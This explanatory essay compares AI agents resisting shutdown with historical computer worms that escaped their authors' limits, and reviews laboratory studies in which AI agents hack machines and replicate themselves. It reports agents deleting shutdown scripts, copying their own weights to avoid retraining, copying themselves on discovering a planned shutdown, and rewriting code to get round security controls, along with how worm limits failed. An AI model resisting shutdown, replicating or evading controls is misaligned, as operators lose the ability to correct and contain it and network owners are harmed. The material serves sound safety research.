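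Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can determine what counts as an agent. People have conflicting wishes and are still considered agents, and few if any organisms are perfectly unified. He suggests that in the fire ant case, biologists could just as well treat the whole worker ant as the agent.

Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious. His book borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. In the exchange recorded by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett objected that the book gave no example of a biologist misled by such thinking. Godfrey-Smith replied with a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, in which organisms reproduce by cloning. Some carry gene A and make a chemical that helps their neighbours. Others carry gene B and make the same chemical by a different route, and carrying both genes is fatal. Carriers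 of A live next to carriers of B, while organisms with neither gene live next to one another. If making the chemical lowers an organism's fitness by 1 unit and receiving it raises fitness by 3, each producer gains 2 and each non-producer gains nothing. Both genes spread, even though A's help never reaches another carrier of A. Someone who assumed that altruism can spread only when a gene helps its own copies would wrongly expect the altruists to die out.

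The example is invented, so it shows that agent talk can mislead but not how often it does, and Godfrey-Smith admits that he has not tallied the good and bad results. Gardner (2019) defends agent talk on the grounds that people solve logical problems much better when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. Both may be right, since thinking in terms of agents can help biologists form hypotheses and still mislead them when they test those hypotheses. For example, anyone who took the early weakening of myxoma virus for a policy of sparing its hosts would have been surprised when some later strains killed every laboratory rabbit they infected.

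### "The model wants to survive"

Talk about AI has the same ambiguity. Suppose an AI agent is partway through a long task when it comes across a script that will shut it down, and it deletes the script. An observer who says that the model wants to survive could mean several things.

Saying that an AI system "wants" to stay running could be shorthand for a disposition that training has selected. Developers often train agents by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour led to a high score. If a shutdown leaves a task unfinished and unfinished tasks score nothing, this training will strengthen any habit that keeps the agent running. The system need not represent its own survival, just as the fungus need not represent a leaf. The likeness to natural selection is loose, because training adjusts one set of weights rather than breeding a population. Whether AI systems are also under natural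 selection is a separate question.

It could also describe internal planning, in which the system predicted that the script would stop it, compared that outcome with others and chose to delete the script. Even then, the system may not value survival for its own sake, because an agent that plans only to finish its task has a reason to keep running until the task is done.

Or the system could be imitating human text. Language models learn from vast amounts of writing in which people fear death and fictional computers fight anyone who tries to switch them off. A model that continues such a story will produce a character who resists shutdown. If software carries out the commands the model writes for that character, they can do real damage, such as deleting a file.

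We can't choose between these readings by taking the intentional stance alone, because we still have to say which desire to attribute. "It wants to survive", "it wants to finish the task" and "it wants to stay in character" are all consistent with the deleted script. Researchers can change the situation and see which desire still fits the behaviour, much as Boillat and colleagues did by adding the smell of a fox.

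| Change to the situation | Trained habit | Imitation of a character | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same facts appear in a dull maintenance log, with nothing that resembles a story | Continues if the familiar cues are still there | Weakens | Changes little |
| The script looks the same, but the agent knows that it is harmless | Often continues | Depends on how the scene reads | Stops |
| The agent cannot delete the script | Keeps trying, or gives up | Does what such a character would do in a story | Looks for another way to keep running |

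These are tendencies, so a single trial would prove little. The training history offers further evidence. If resistance already appears in an early version of the model that has only learned to predict text, trial-and-error training cannot be its original source, and imitation becomes more likely. If resistance appears only after trial-and-error training, and disappears when developers repeat that training without penalising interruptions, the training probably produced it. The resistance could still be either a simple habit or a plan, since trial and error can also teach a system to plan.

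An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of planning, because a model imitating a schemer will also write out a scheme. Stronger evidence would come from finding a pattern inside the model that tracks whether a shutdown is coming, altering that pattern, and seeing the agent's behavior change to match. Preparations that become useful only later would also be evidence of planning, especially if neither the training tasks nor familiar stories contain anything similar.

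The explanations can also overlap. A model that imitates a skilled planner well enough to succeed at new tasks must be doing some planning itself, whatever prompted the imitation.

Suppose an agent has deleted ten shutdown scripts, each time doing the same damage. Its operators cannot tell from that record alone what it will do when the threat takes a new form, such as an email from a manager saying the project ends on Friday. If the deletions came from a habit tied to shutdown scripts, the email would probably have no effect. If the agent was imitating a character, it might plead or make threats, depending on the email's tone. If it was planning, it might act before Friday, and it might also leave the script alone in any trial it recognised as a trial. A run of trials in which the agent leaves the scripts alone is therefore good evidence that a habit has gone, but much weaker evidence that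 a planner has changed its aims.

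## How did worms written for a limited purpose escape it?

Every computer worm had an author who wrote it for a purpose. Some authors included limits, such as how many copies to run, what to damage or when to stop. These limits often failed, usually for reasons that had little to do with malice.

### Creeper and the Xerox worms

In 1971, Bob Thomas of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) says Creeper would start printing a file, stop, find another computer, transfer itself there and start running again. It ran on one machine at a time, so it could not multiply. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. A companion program called Reaper moved through the network, looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

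Shoch and Hupp's own worms, built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, did useful work on computers that were idle at night. The centre had over 100 of its Alto computers on a local network. Each worm consisted of segments running on different machines, and every segment stored the intended size of the whole worm. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others searched for an idle machine to run a replacement. The worms did not break into machines, because a machine had to accept a request to restart over the network. They also contained no code for writing to a machine's disk.

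One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and when someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed as it started. Failed segments sent no reports, so the working ones kept looking for replacements. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, but the researchers had built in an emergency message that told every segment to stop. It worked, though by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

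Each segment carried a number that set how many live segments the worm should have. The worm always had fewer than that, but nothing limited how many machines it could try. A broken connection could also make a worm grow, even if every copy was sound. If someone disconnected the two segments of a two-segment worm from each other, each would treat the other as lost and start a replacement. Reconnecting the network then left two worms instead of one.

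The researchers made later worms more stable by having the segments exchange more information. A segment that repeatedly received no reports shut itself down, and a separate "worm watcher" program could restrict or stop a worm that grew too large. After the initial tests, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he wanted the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention.

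Morris's intent in 1988 is less certain. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* says that he declined an interview with Cornell's commission of inquiry, which could only speculate and thought he might have had no explicit purpose. Spafford criticised people who claimed to know the motive from the program's behaviour, but he noted that the code contained nothing to deliberately damage a system and nothing to stop the spread.

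Multiple copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine down and make the worm easier to detect, so Morris had the program check whether a machine already had a copy. But administrators could keep the worm out by making their machines falsely answer "yes". According to the Second Circuit, Morris therefore had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". Shutting down a machine killed any running copy, and because shutdowns typically happened every week or two, he expected them to clear the extra copies.

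Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, describes the rule a little differently. In his reading of the code, one copy in seven became "immortal" because it never checked for other copies. Under either description, about one surplus copy in seven kept running.

The reproduction number shows how badly this choice suited the network. Suppose that every machine within reach is already infected and that machines shut down once a week. The average number of lasting extra copies that one copy makes is then:

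R = attempts per day × 7 days × 1/7

The sevens cancel, so R equals the number of attempts per day. The number of copies stays steady only if each copy makes no more than one attempt a day on machines that are already infected. But Spafford found that a copy cleared its record of infected machines every 12 hours and might then attack the same ones again. On a local network of 50 vulnerable machines, it could make 98 attempts a day on the other 49. To keep R below 1 there, Morris would have needed a ratio below one in 686. The calculation ignores the slowing of overloaded machines, but his ratio was too high by a factor of about a hundred, and one in ten or one in twenty would also have been too high.

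The check was also faulty. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found that it often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other, or when a machine was busy. A copy that failed the check could keep running and ignore all later checks. Since surplus copies made machines busy, the check was more likely to fail on machines that already had many copies. Even a copy that was due to quit first gathered a list of targets and tried passwords. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis emphasised the timing faults. Both would have raised the number of copies, but neither Spafford nor Eichin and Rochlis measured how much each contributed.

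At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting to run on one machine reached 100, compared with the usual evening figure of below 10 for such a machine. Princeton's main machine crashed when its average reached 68. Morris had no way to recall the worm. A friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so disrupted that the message took more than a day to get through. Some sites had also shut off their mail to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the instructions for removing it.

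The one-in-seven rule existed to stop other people from interfering with the worm. It made the worm harder to block, but it also weakened the only limit on the number of copies.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Eichin and Rochlis trace the usual figure of 6,000 to the evening after the release, when staff at MIT told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some reported the result as "at least 6,000".

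Spafford put the share of machines infected at under 5%, which would mean fewer than 3,000, and in 2003 gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. A message from Stanford claimed that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on that campus, about 2,500 of them. If so, the lower estimate would leave few infected machines anywhere else. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) still gives 6,000.

### Stuxnet

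A worm can reach more machines or do more harm than its author intended. Morris's worm did both, because the copies themselves caused the harm by using up computing time. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, but its damage was mostly limited to that target.

The Stuxnet worm sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec's dossier is the most detailed account of the code, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German industrial control systems consultant Ralph Langner, analyses the attack. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to enter on a device that someone carried in, such as a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It then had to spread between ordinary Windows computers to reach the few used to program the centrifuges'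 controllers.

Stuxnet's payload, the part that does the damage, acted only under very narrow conditions. One part checked for particular Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and run between 807 and 1,210 hertz. If everything matched, Stuxnet changed the motor speeds. Another part was written for equipment in groups of 164, the number of centrifuges in each group at Natanz. On a computer in an office or a cement works, the conditions were not met and the payload did nothing.

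Stuxnet's developers also limited its spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Even so, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. That count includes only machines that contacted the worm's control servers, so it leaves out infected machines with no internet connection.

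The limit of three applied to each stick, but an infected computer could pass the worm to any number of new sticks. Symantec traced about 12,000 of the infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. If each infected computer infects three more, ten initial infections become 98,410 after eight generations. The worm could also spread across local networks, where the limit of three did not apply. The end date limited how long the worm could spread, but a worm that triples each generation can infect every computer within its reach long before its end date.

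Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. There are no confirmed cases of it wrecking equipment elsewhere. The oil company Chevron, for example, found the worm on its network and reported no damage. Victims still had to find and remove it, and the spread also ended the operation's secrecy. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus discovered the worm while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting.

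Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet's spread was a mistake. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials blamed a programming error for letting the worm out of Natanz. Langner argued that its designers expected and accepted that it would reach outsiders, because they had built it to report back from the computers it infected. Symantec's evidence favours Langner, since the first infections it traced were at outside organisations, and the worm was spreading between companies before it could have escaped from Natanz. But even if the designers expected some spread, they may not have expected it to reach 100,000 computers.

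### Welchia, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2003 an unknown author released Welchia, apparently to repair the damage from another worm, Blaster. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the computer. Its author also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. But each copy sent a signal to every address before attacking it, to check that a computer was there, and thousands of copies doing this at once clogged networks. Welchia disrupted check-in at Air Canada and, in September, shut down the US State Department's visa screening system for several hours. Testing the program on one machine would not have revealed the problem, because a single copy would have gone almost unnoticed.

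WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded at least $300 to restore them. It spread from 12 May 2017 using EternalBlue, a break-in tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed for the limited purpose of spying. The tool was stolen or leaked, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it a month before the attack. Europol estimated that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service estimated that it led to over 19,000 cancelled appointments. Victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom.

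Each copy of WannaCry began by trying to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw that nobody owned the domain and registered it to track the infections, which unintentionally stopped most of the outbreak. He later suggested that the check was meant to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer every request. The registration could not restore files already encrypted or protect networks where the worm could not reach the domain, and other people soon released versions without the check.

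NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The United States and Britain attribute it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have decrypted the files even if the victim paid. Once inside a company, it spread to any machine it could reach, including those in offices abroad. An early count by the security company ESET found about 80% of infections in Ukraine, but companies based elsewhere suffered some of the largest known losses. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

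The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg, who published it in *Wired* in 2018. The White House has not published the calculation. Six large victims reported or estimated losses that can be added up:

| Company | Loss, in millions of dollars |
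|---|---|
| Merck | 870 |
| FedEx | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | 384 |
| Maersk | up to 300 |
| Mondelez | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 129 |
| Total | about 2,270 |

The remaining three-quarters of the $10 billion would have to come from Ukraine and from companies that gave no figures. That is possible, since the worm hit hundreds of Ukrainian organisations, but outsiders cannot check it. That figure is best treated as an informed guess about the order of magnitude.

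It is also unclear how much of the foreign damage was an accident. The choice of M.E.Doc suggests that the attackers were aiming at Ukraine, but they put nothing in the code to keep it from spreading abroad, and they may not have cared whether it did. Some analysts think they also wanted to warn foreign companies against doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the apparent escape was intended.

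### Could AI agents repeat these failures?

The worms' limits failed in four main ways.

| Failure | Clearest case | What the author relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Morris worm | A ratio of one in seven, plus regular shutdowns |
| Wrong model of the network | Xerox worm, Welchia | Silence meaning that a segment was dead; checking for computers costing almost nothing |
| Limits that bind the payload but not the spread | Stuxnet | An exact description of the target |
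| Deliberate indifference | NotPetya, WannaCry | Little or nothing |

Some cases fit more than one row. Morris set the wrong ratio because he misjudged how often copies would meet, which is also an error about the network. Indifference can also be hard to tell from carelessness. According to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, the university's commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, even though the worm contained no destructive code.

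An AI agent that copies itself would face the same problem with parameters. Its operator might let each copy start one helper when it has too much work, and find in a small test that the number of copies settles at five. On a larger network, where copies create work for one another, the same rule could keep R above 1. Unlike the Morris worm, which could not tell that it was overloading a machine, a capable agent might notice the overload and stop, if its instructions or training gave it a reason to. If each copy carried its own model, the size of the files would also slow the spread.

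Stuxnet's way of limiting damage would be hard to reproduce in an AI agent. Its developers knew exactly which equipment they wanted to hit, and a program can check for 33 frequency converters. An agent told to repair insecure servers belonging to one client has to judge who owns each server. If it copies itself to a machine before working this out, the instruction limits what the copy does there but not where it spreads. The agent's instructions are also much less specific than Stuxnet's payload, so a
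misplaced copy could find some way to apply them to almost any computer, while Stuxnet had nothing to sabotage on a machine without its target equipment.

An indifferent developer can cause harm without making a technical mistake, so better engineering by careful developers would not prevent it. Anyone who builds an agent on an open-weight model can leave out the limits. Somebody might also release a self-copying agent to do good, perhaps to remove another one, and disrupt the networks it was supposed to help, as happened with Welchia.

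The Xerox failure is probably the easiest to repeat, because it requires neither bad intentions nor an unusual program. Companies already run software that replaces a program when it stops responding. An agent told to keep three copies running could do the same. If a network fault cut the copies off from each other, each might start two more, making nine in all. If new copies kept crashing before they could report, the agent might go on starting them indefinitely.

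When the Xerox worm received no signal, it recruited another machine, and when WannaCry received none, it kept running, so somebody had to get a signal to every copy to stop either worm. A developer can reverse this by making each copy renew its permission to run, say once an hour, and shut down if no renewal arrives. A broken connection then reduces the number of copies. However, a network fault also stops copies that are doing useful work, which gives operators a reason to lengthen the hour to a week or remove the rule. The rule also has to run somewhere the agent cannot change it, because an agent that can edit its own software could delete the check while trying to fix unexplained shutdowns.

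## Can AI systems already copy themselves and spread?

AI systems can do this in laboratory tests. Several AI models that anyone can download have broken into a machine, set up a working copy of themselves on it, and produced copies that did the same to another machine. But researchers had built the machines to be easy to break into, and nobody was defending them. The experiments also differ in how much of the work the researchers did for the AI system.

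### Being able to replicate and trying to

An AI system has the capability to replicate if it can succeed when it tries, and the propensity if it tries without being told to. For a conventional worm, only capability is in question, because its author has already decided that it will spread. An AI system with no propensity to replicate can also spread if somebody tells it to. Propensity matters for the separate worry that a system might leave its developer's control when nobody asked it to.

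The current form of this worry comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat.

Such an agent must obtain computing power, move the weights and software to the new machine, start the copy, and keep it running when people try to remove it. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, measured the skills for these four stages separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task.

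That standard is lenient, because a 7% chance of success on each attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. Chances also multiply across stages, so an agent that gets through each of four stages half the time completes all four only about 6% of the time. RepliBench therefore shows which skills a model has, but not how often it would replicate from start to finish.

### The Fudan experiments

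Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), used two models. It counted a replication as successful if the AI system, without human help, created a separate system that had the same functions and stayed running.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, all with the same scaffolding. The researchers told each system to replicate itself into a new container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and gave it the login details for obtaining one. The system had to transfer its own files, install the software they needed, and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers had deliberately left some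 necessary packages off the list of required software, so the system had to work out what was missing. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times each. A model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher general test scores tended to be better at replicating.

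OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks and concluded that the models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies' tests failed to show all that the models could do, and criticise them for not publishing enough detail about their scaffolding. Weak scaffolding may well explain part of the difference. But the Fudan systems also had an easier first stage, since they had a valid login and their weights were in a folder they could read. A model that runs only on its developer's servers would first have to copy its weights off those servers.

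The new container was also on the same physical server as the original. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an agent to deploy its replica "onto other machines or clusters". The Fudan experiments therefore give good evidence that an ordinary open-weight model can move and restart itself, but little evidence that it could obtain a machine to move to.

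### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could copy itself without being given a login. They put the agent in one container and a web application with a single planted security flaw in another. They then told the agent to gain control of the second container and install a full copy of the model and its software there, with no further human help. A run succeeded if the copy answered queries.

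The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Agent | Model it copied | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Weights in place | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
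| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 already gained control of the target every time, so Opus 4.6 improved on it only in moving the files and getting the model to run. At least on easy targets, Claude had more trouble with this routine installation work than with hacking. OpenAI's models also improved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 combined runs, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what current systems can do.

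The 81% figure applies only to attacks by Opus 4.6. When Opus installs Qwen3.5-122B on a machine, it is installing a different AI system that lacks its skill at attacking. Qwen carries out the next attack, and it succeeds far less often.

Air and colleagues also say that the small Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model moved its own, smaller set of weights and could hand the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 moved about 119 gigabytes in a single session. With so few runs, either model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

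All these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. Counting those, it produced a working copy in 7% of runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but in a spreading population, a copy that refuses makes no further copies unless whoever released it first trained the refusals away, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

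### From copy to copy

Air and colleagues tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and used it as the starting point for many runs against a new target. They then repeated the process from a second-generation copy.

The success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed, so the fall does not prove that the copies were worse than the original. The copies gained control more often, in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% at the first hop. Once in control, though, they produced a working copy only 9% and 7% of the time, compared with 30% for the original. The researchers blame most failures at this stage on transfers that ran out of time and agents that filled up their working memory. Better scaffolding could probably fix both problems.

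In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies then spread to machines in Finland and India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. This single success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. The researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name, so no copy had to search for one.

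### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge built a worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These were a mix of servers, workstations and smaller devices such as those that run building equipment. The worm had to search for its targets, with no advance information about what was on the network or how to get in. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

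On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and set up a running copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some lines of copies reached a seventh generation. Only 44% of individual attempts to gain control succeeded. Attempts failed most often because the model chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, with different copies returning to the same machine. Some machines must have been much harder to control than others, because on average the worm never gained full control of about ten. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, and the worm would soon control nearly every machine.

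Three other machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Unlike a fixed replicator, the worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it got a copy running there 88% of the time. The model kept making mistakes when it installed software by itself, so the researchers gave it purpose-built tools for packaging and launching copies. Air and colleagues gave their agents no such tools, so the two experiments are hard to compare at this stage.

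Most of the 20.4 copies also lacked a model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having a graphics processor (GPU) that could run a large model. Copies on the other machines were software that sent questions to a model elsewhere. Even on those five, the worm did not have to install the model during the main runs. The researchers had too few GPUs to run 15 networks that way, so they served every copy from a shared pool. They tested the full installation in a smaller, separate experiment, where it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. If AI self-replication means setting up the weights as well as the software, only that smaller experiment tested it.

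This arrangement may be more worrying than full self-replication. A worm that needs a GPU on every machine can infect few of them, while one that needs a GPU on only some machines can also use office computers and cheap devices. But those lightweight copies stop working if defenders cut them off from every machine that runs the model.

After failing, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls. The researchers enforced its limits from outside the infected machines, where the worm had no access, and checked those machines directly instead of relying on its logs.

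### Would it work on a real network?

Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one flaw that the worm could in principle exploit, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The Palisade targets were even easier to attack. On a real network, vulnerable machines are mixed in with well-maintained ones, and someone may be monitoring for intrusions.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks this makes a large difference. In comments on the Palisade study reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he described many of the test environments as "like soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be very conspicuous. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*,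 likewise judges that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Air and colleagues accept that large transfers can expose an agent, but reply that such transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. O'Reilly's objection seems right for an ordinary office, but few machines there could run the model anyway. Most of the machines that could are in data centres and research clusters, where another 100-gigabyte transfer might go unnoticed. The objection is also weaker against the Toronto design, in which most copies never receive the model.

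A replication in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. But that median probably includes many intruders who tried to avoid detection, and defenders might notice a worm much sooner if it moves huge files. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding enough poorly protected machines that have a suitable GPU and are reachable from the internet. They did not test whether an AI system could find them.

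Persistence, the last of the four stages, has the weakest evidence. Nobody tried to remove the Palisade agents or the Toronto worm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the whole case for autonomous replication as "speculative" because it finds that the 2025 Fudan study supports the case and RepliBench contradicts it. The two may conflict less than they seem to, since the Fudan researchers supplied the login while RepliBench also tested how well a model could obtain resources. Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues have since demonstrated the break-in and the copying together. They have not shown that copies can survive a determined attempt to remove them, so that part of the review's criticism still applies.

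By the end of October 2026, no confirmed case seems to have come to light of an AI system installing working copies of itself outside an experiment. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of nobody who had done this with a locally run language model. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still described it as a future event in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, and reported a warning from Anthropic that it would happen soon. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a break-in is only the first stage of replication. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because victims may not notice a copy or may keep quiet about it.

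### Do AI systems try to replicate on their own?

In the main Fudan, Palisade and Toronto experiments, researchers instructed the AI to spread, so the results don't show how likely an AI is to try without being told to. Other tests have measured this, and the likelihood depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after its developers had trained it on documents implying that they would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without training on those documents, the rate was 0.5%.

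Pan and colleagues also gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that somebody intended to shut them down. In some attempts, the system copied itself to another machine without being told to. The researchers describe this as a spontaneous decision to survive to fulfil a long-term goal. But an agent trained on many stories about escaping computers might do the same, and a few successful attempts cannot show which explanation is right.

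Replication can also be a by-product of an ordinary job. In another experiment that Air and colleagues cite, over half the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test, in which an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. A newer version adds an automated process that regularly shuts down parts of the service to save resources. An agent that starts more copies in response may be doing what its operator asked, much as the Xerox worm did when it replaced segments that had stopped reporting. The copies use the same computing power whether or not the agent wants to escape.

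The UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. For now, people who deliberately release a self-replicating system seem a more immediate danger than a system that escapes on its own. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* take this view, and worry most about criminals using AI agents to automate existing hacking techniques.

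### What the companies' policies require

As measured capability rose, Anthropic and OpenAI made autonomous replication less important in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and according to Air and colleagues, the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a list of research topics, so it no longer delays a release.

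Both companies made these changes before the Palisade and Toronto results appeared. Neither policy would require stricter safeguards for a model just because it replicated reliably in tests like these. Other abilities might still trigger them, particularly the ability to break into well-defended systems. But Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 gained control of the Palisade target about equally often, so a test of hacking on that target would have missed the rise in working copies from 6% to 81%.

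## Can epidemic models of worms forecast the spread of AI?

Epidemic models describe the early growth of the worms Code Red and Slammer well, but researchers fitted them to outbreaks that had already happened. Forecasting the spread of an AI system would require knowing the model's parameters in advance. So far, estimates of these parameters come from a few laboratory networks, and putting them into the simplest model gives anywhere from five to more than 50,000 copies after a day.

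### The SIS and SIR models

Suppose a network has N machines and an infected machine is equally likely to reach any other. Let s be the fraction of machines that are vulnerable but not infected, and i the fraction that are infected. Let β be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if all the others were vulnerable. Let γ be the hourly rate at which people clean each infected machine, so an infection lasts 1/γ hours on average.

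In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a cleaned machine can catch the infection again, so s is always 1 − i. Infected machines would cause βi new infections an hour, but only a fraction 1 − i of their attempts land on a machine that does not already have the infection. Subtracting the machines that people clean gives the rate at which i changes:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

At the start i is tiny, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (β − γ)i. The infection therefore grows only if β is larger than γ. Each infection lasts 1/γ hours and causes β new ones an hour, so R is β/γ, and requiring β to be larger than γ is the same as the usual condition that R must exceed 1. Growth stops at i = 1 − 1/R, when machines are being cleaned as fast as they are infected. If R is 2, the infected share stays at half indefinitely.

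In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a cleaned machine becomes immune. If r is the fraction of machines that are immune, then:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The number of infected machines now peaks when s has fallen to 1/R, then falls to zero. If R is 2, about 15% of the machines are infected at the peak, and about 80% are infected at some point.

A single worm can fit either model, depending on how people respond to it. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, was stored only in a machine's memory. As Serazzi and Zanero explain in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, restarting an infected machine removed the worm but left the machine open to reinfection, while installing the patch made the machine immune.

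### Viruses on diskettes

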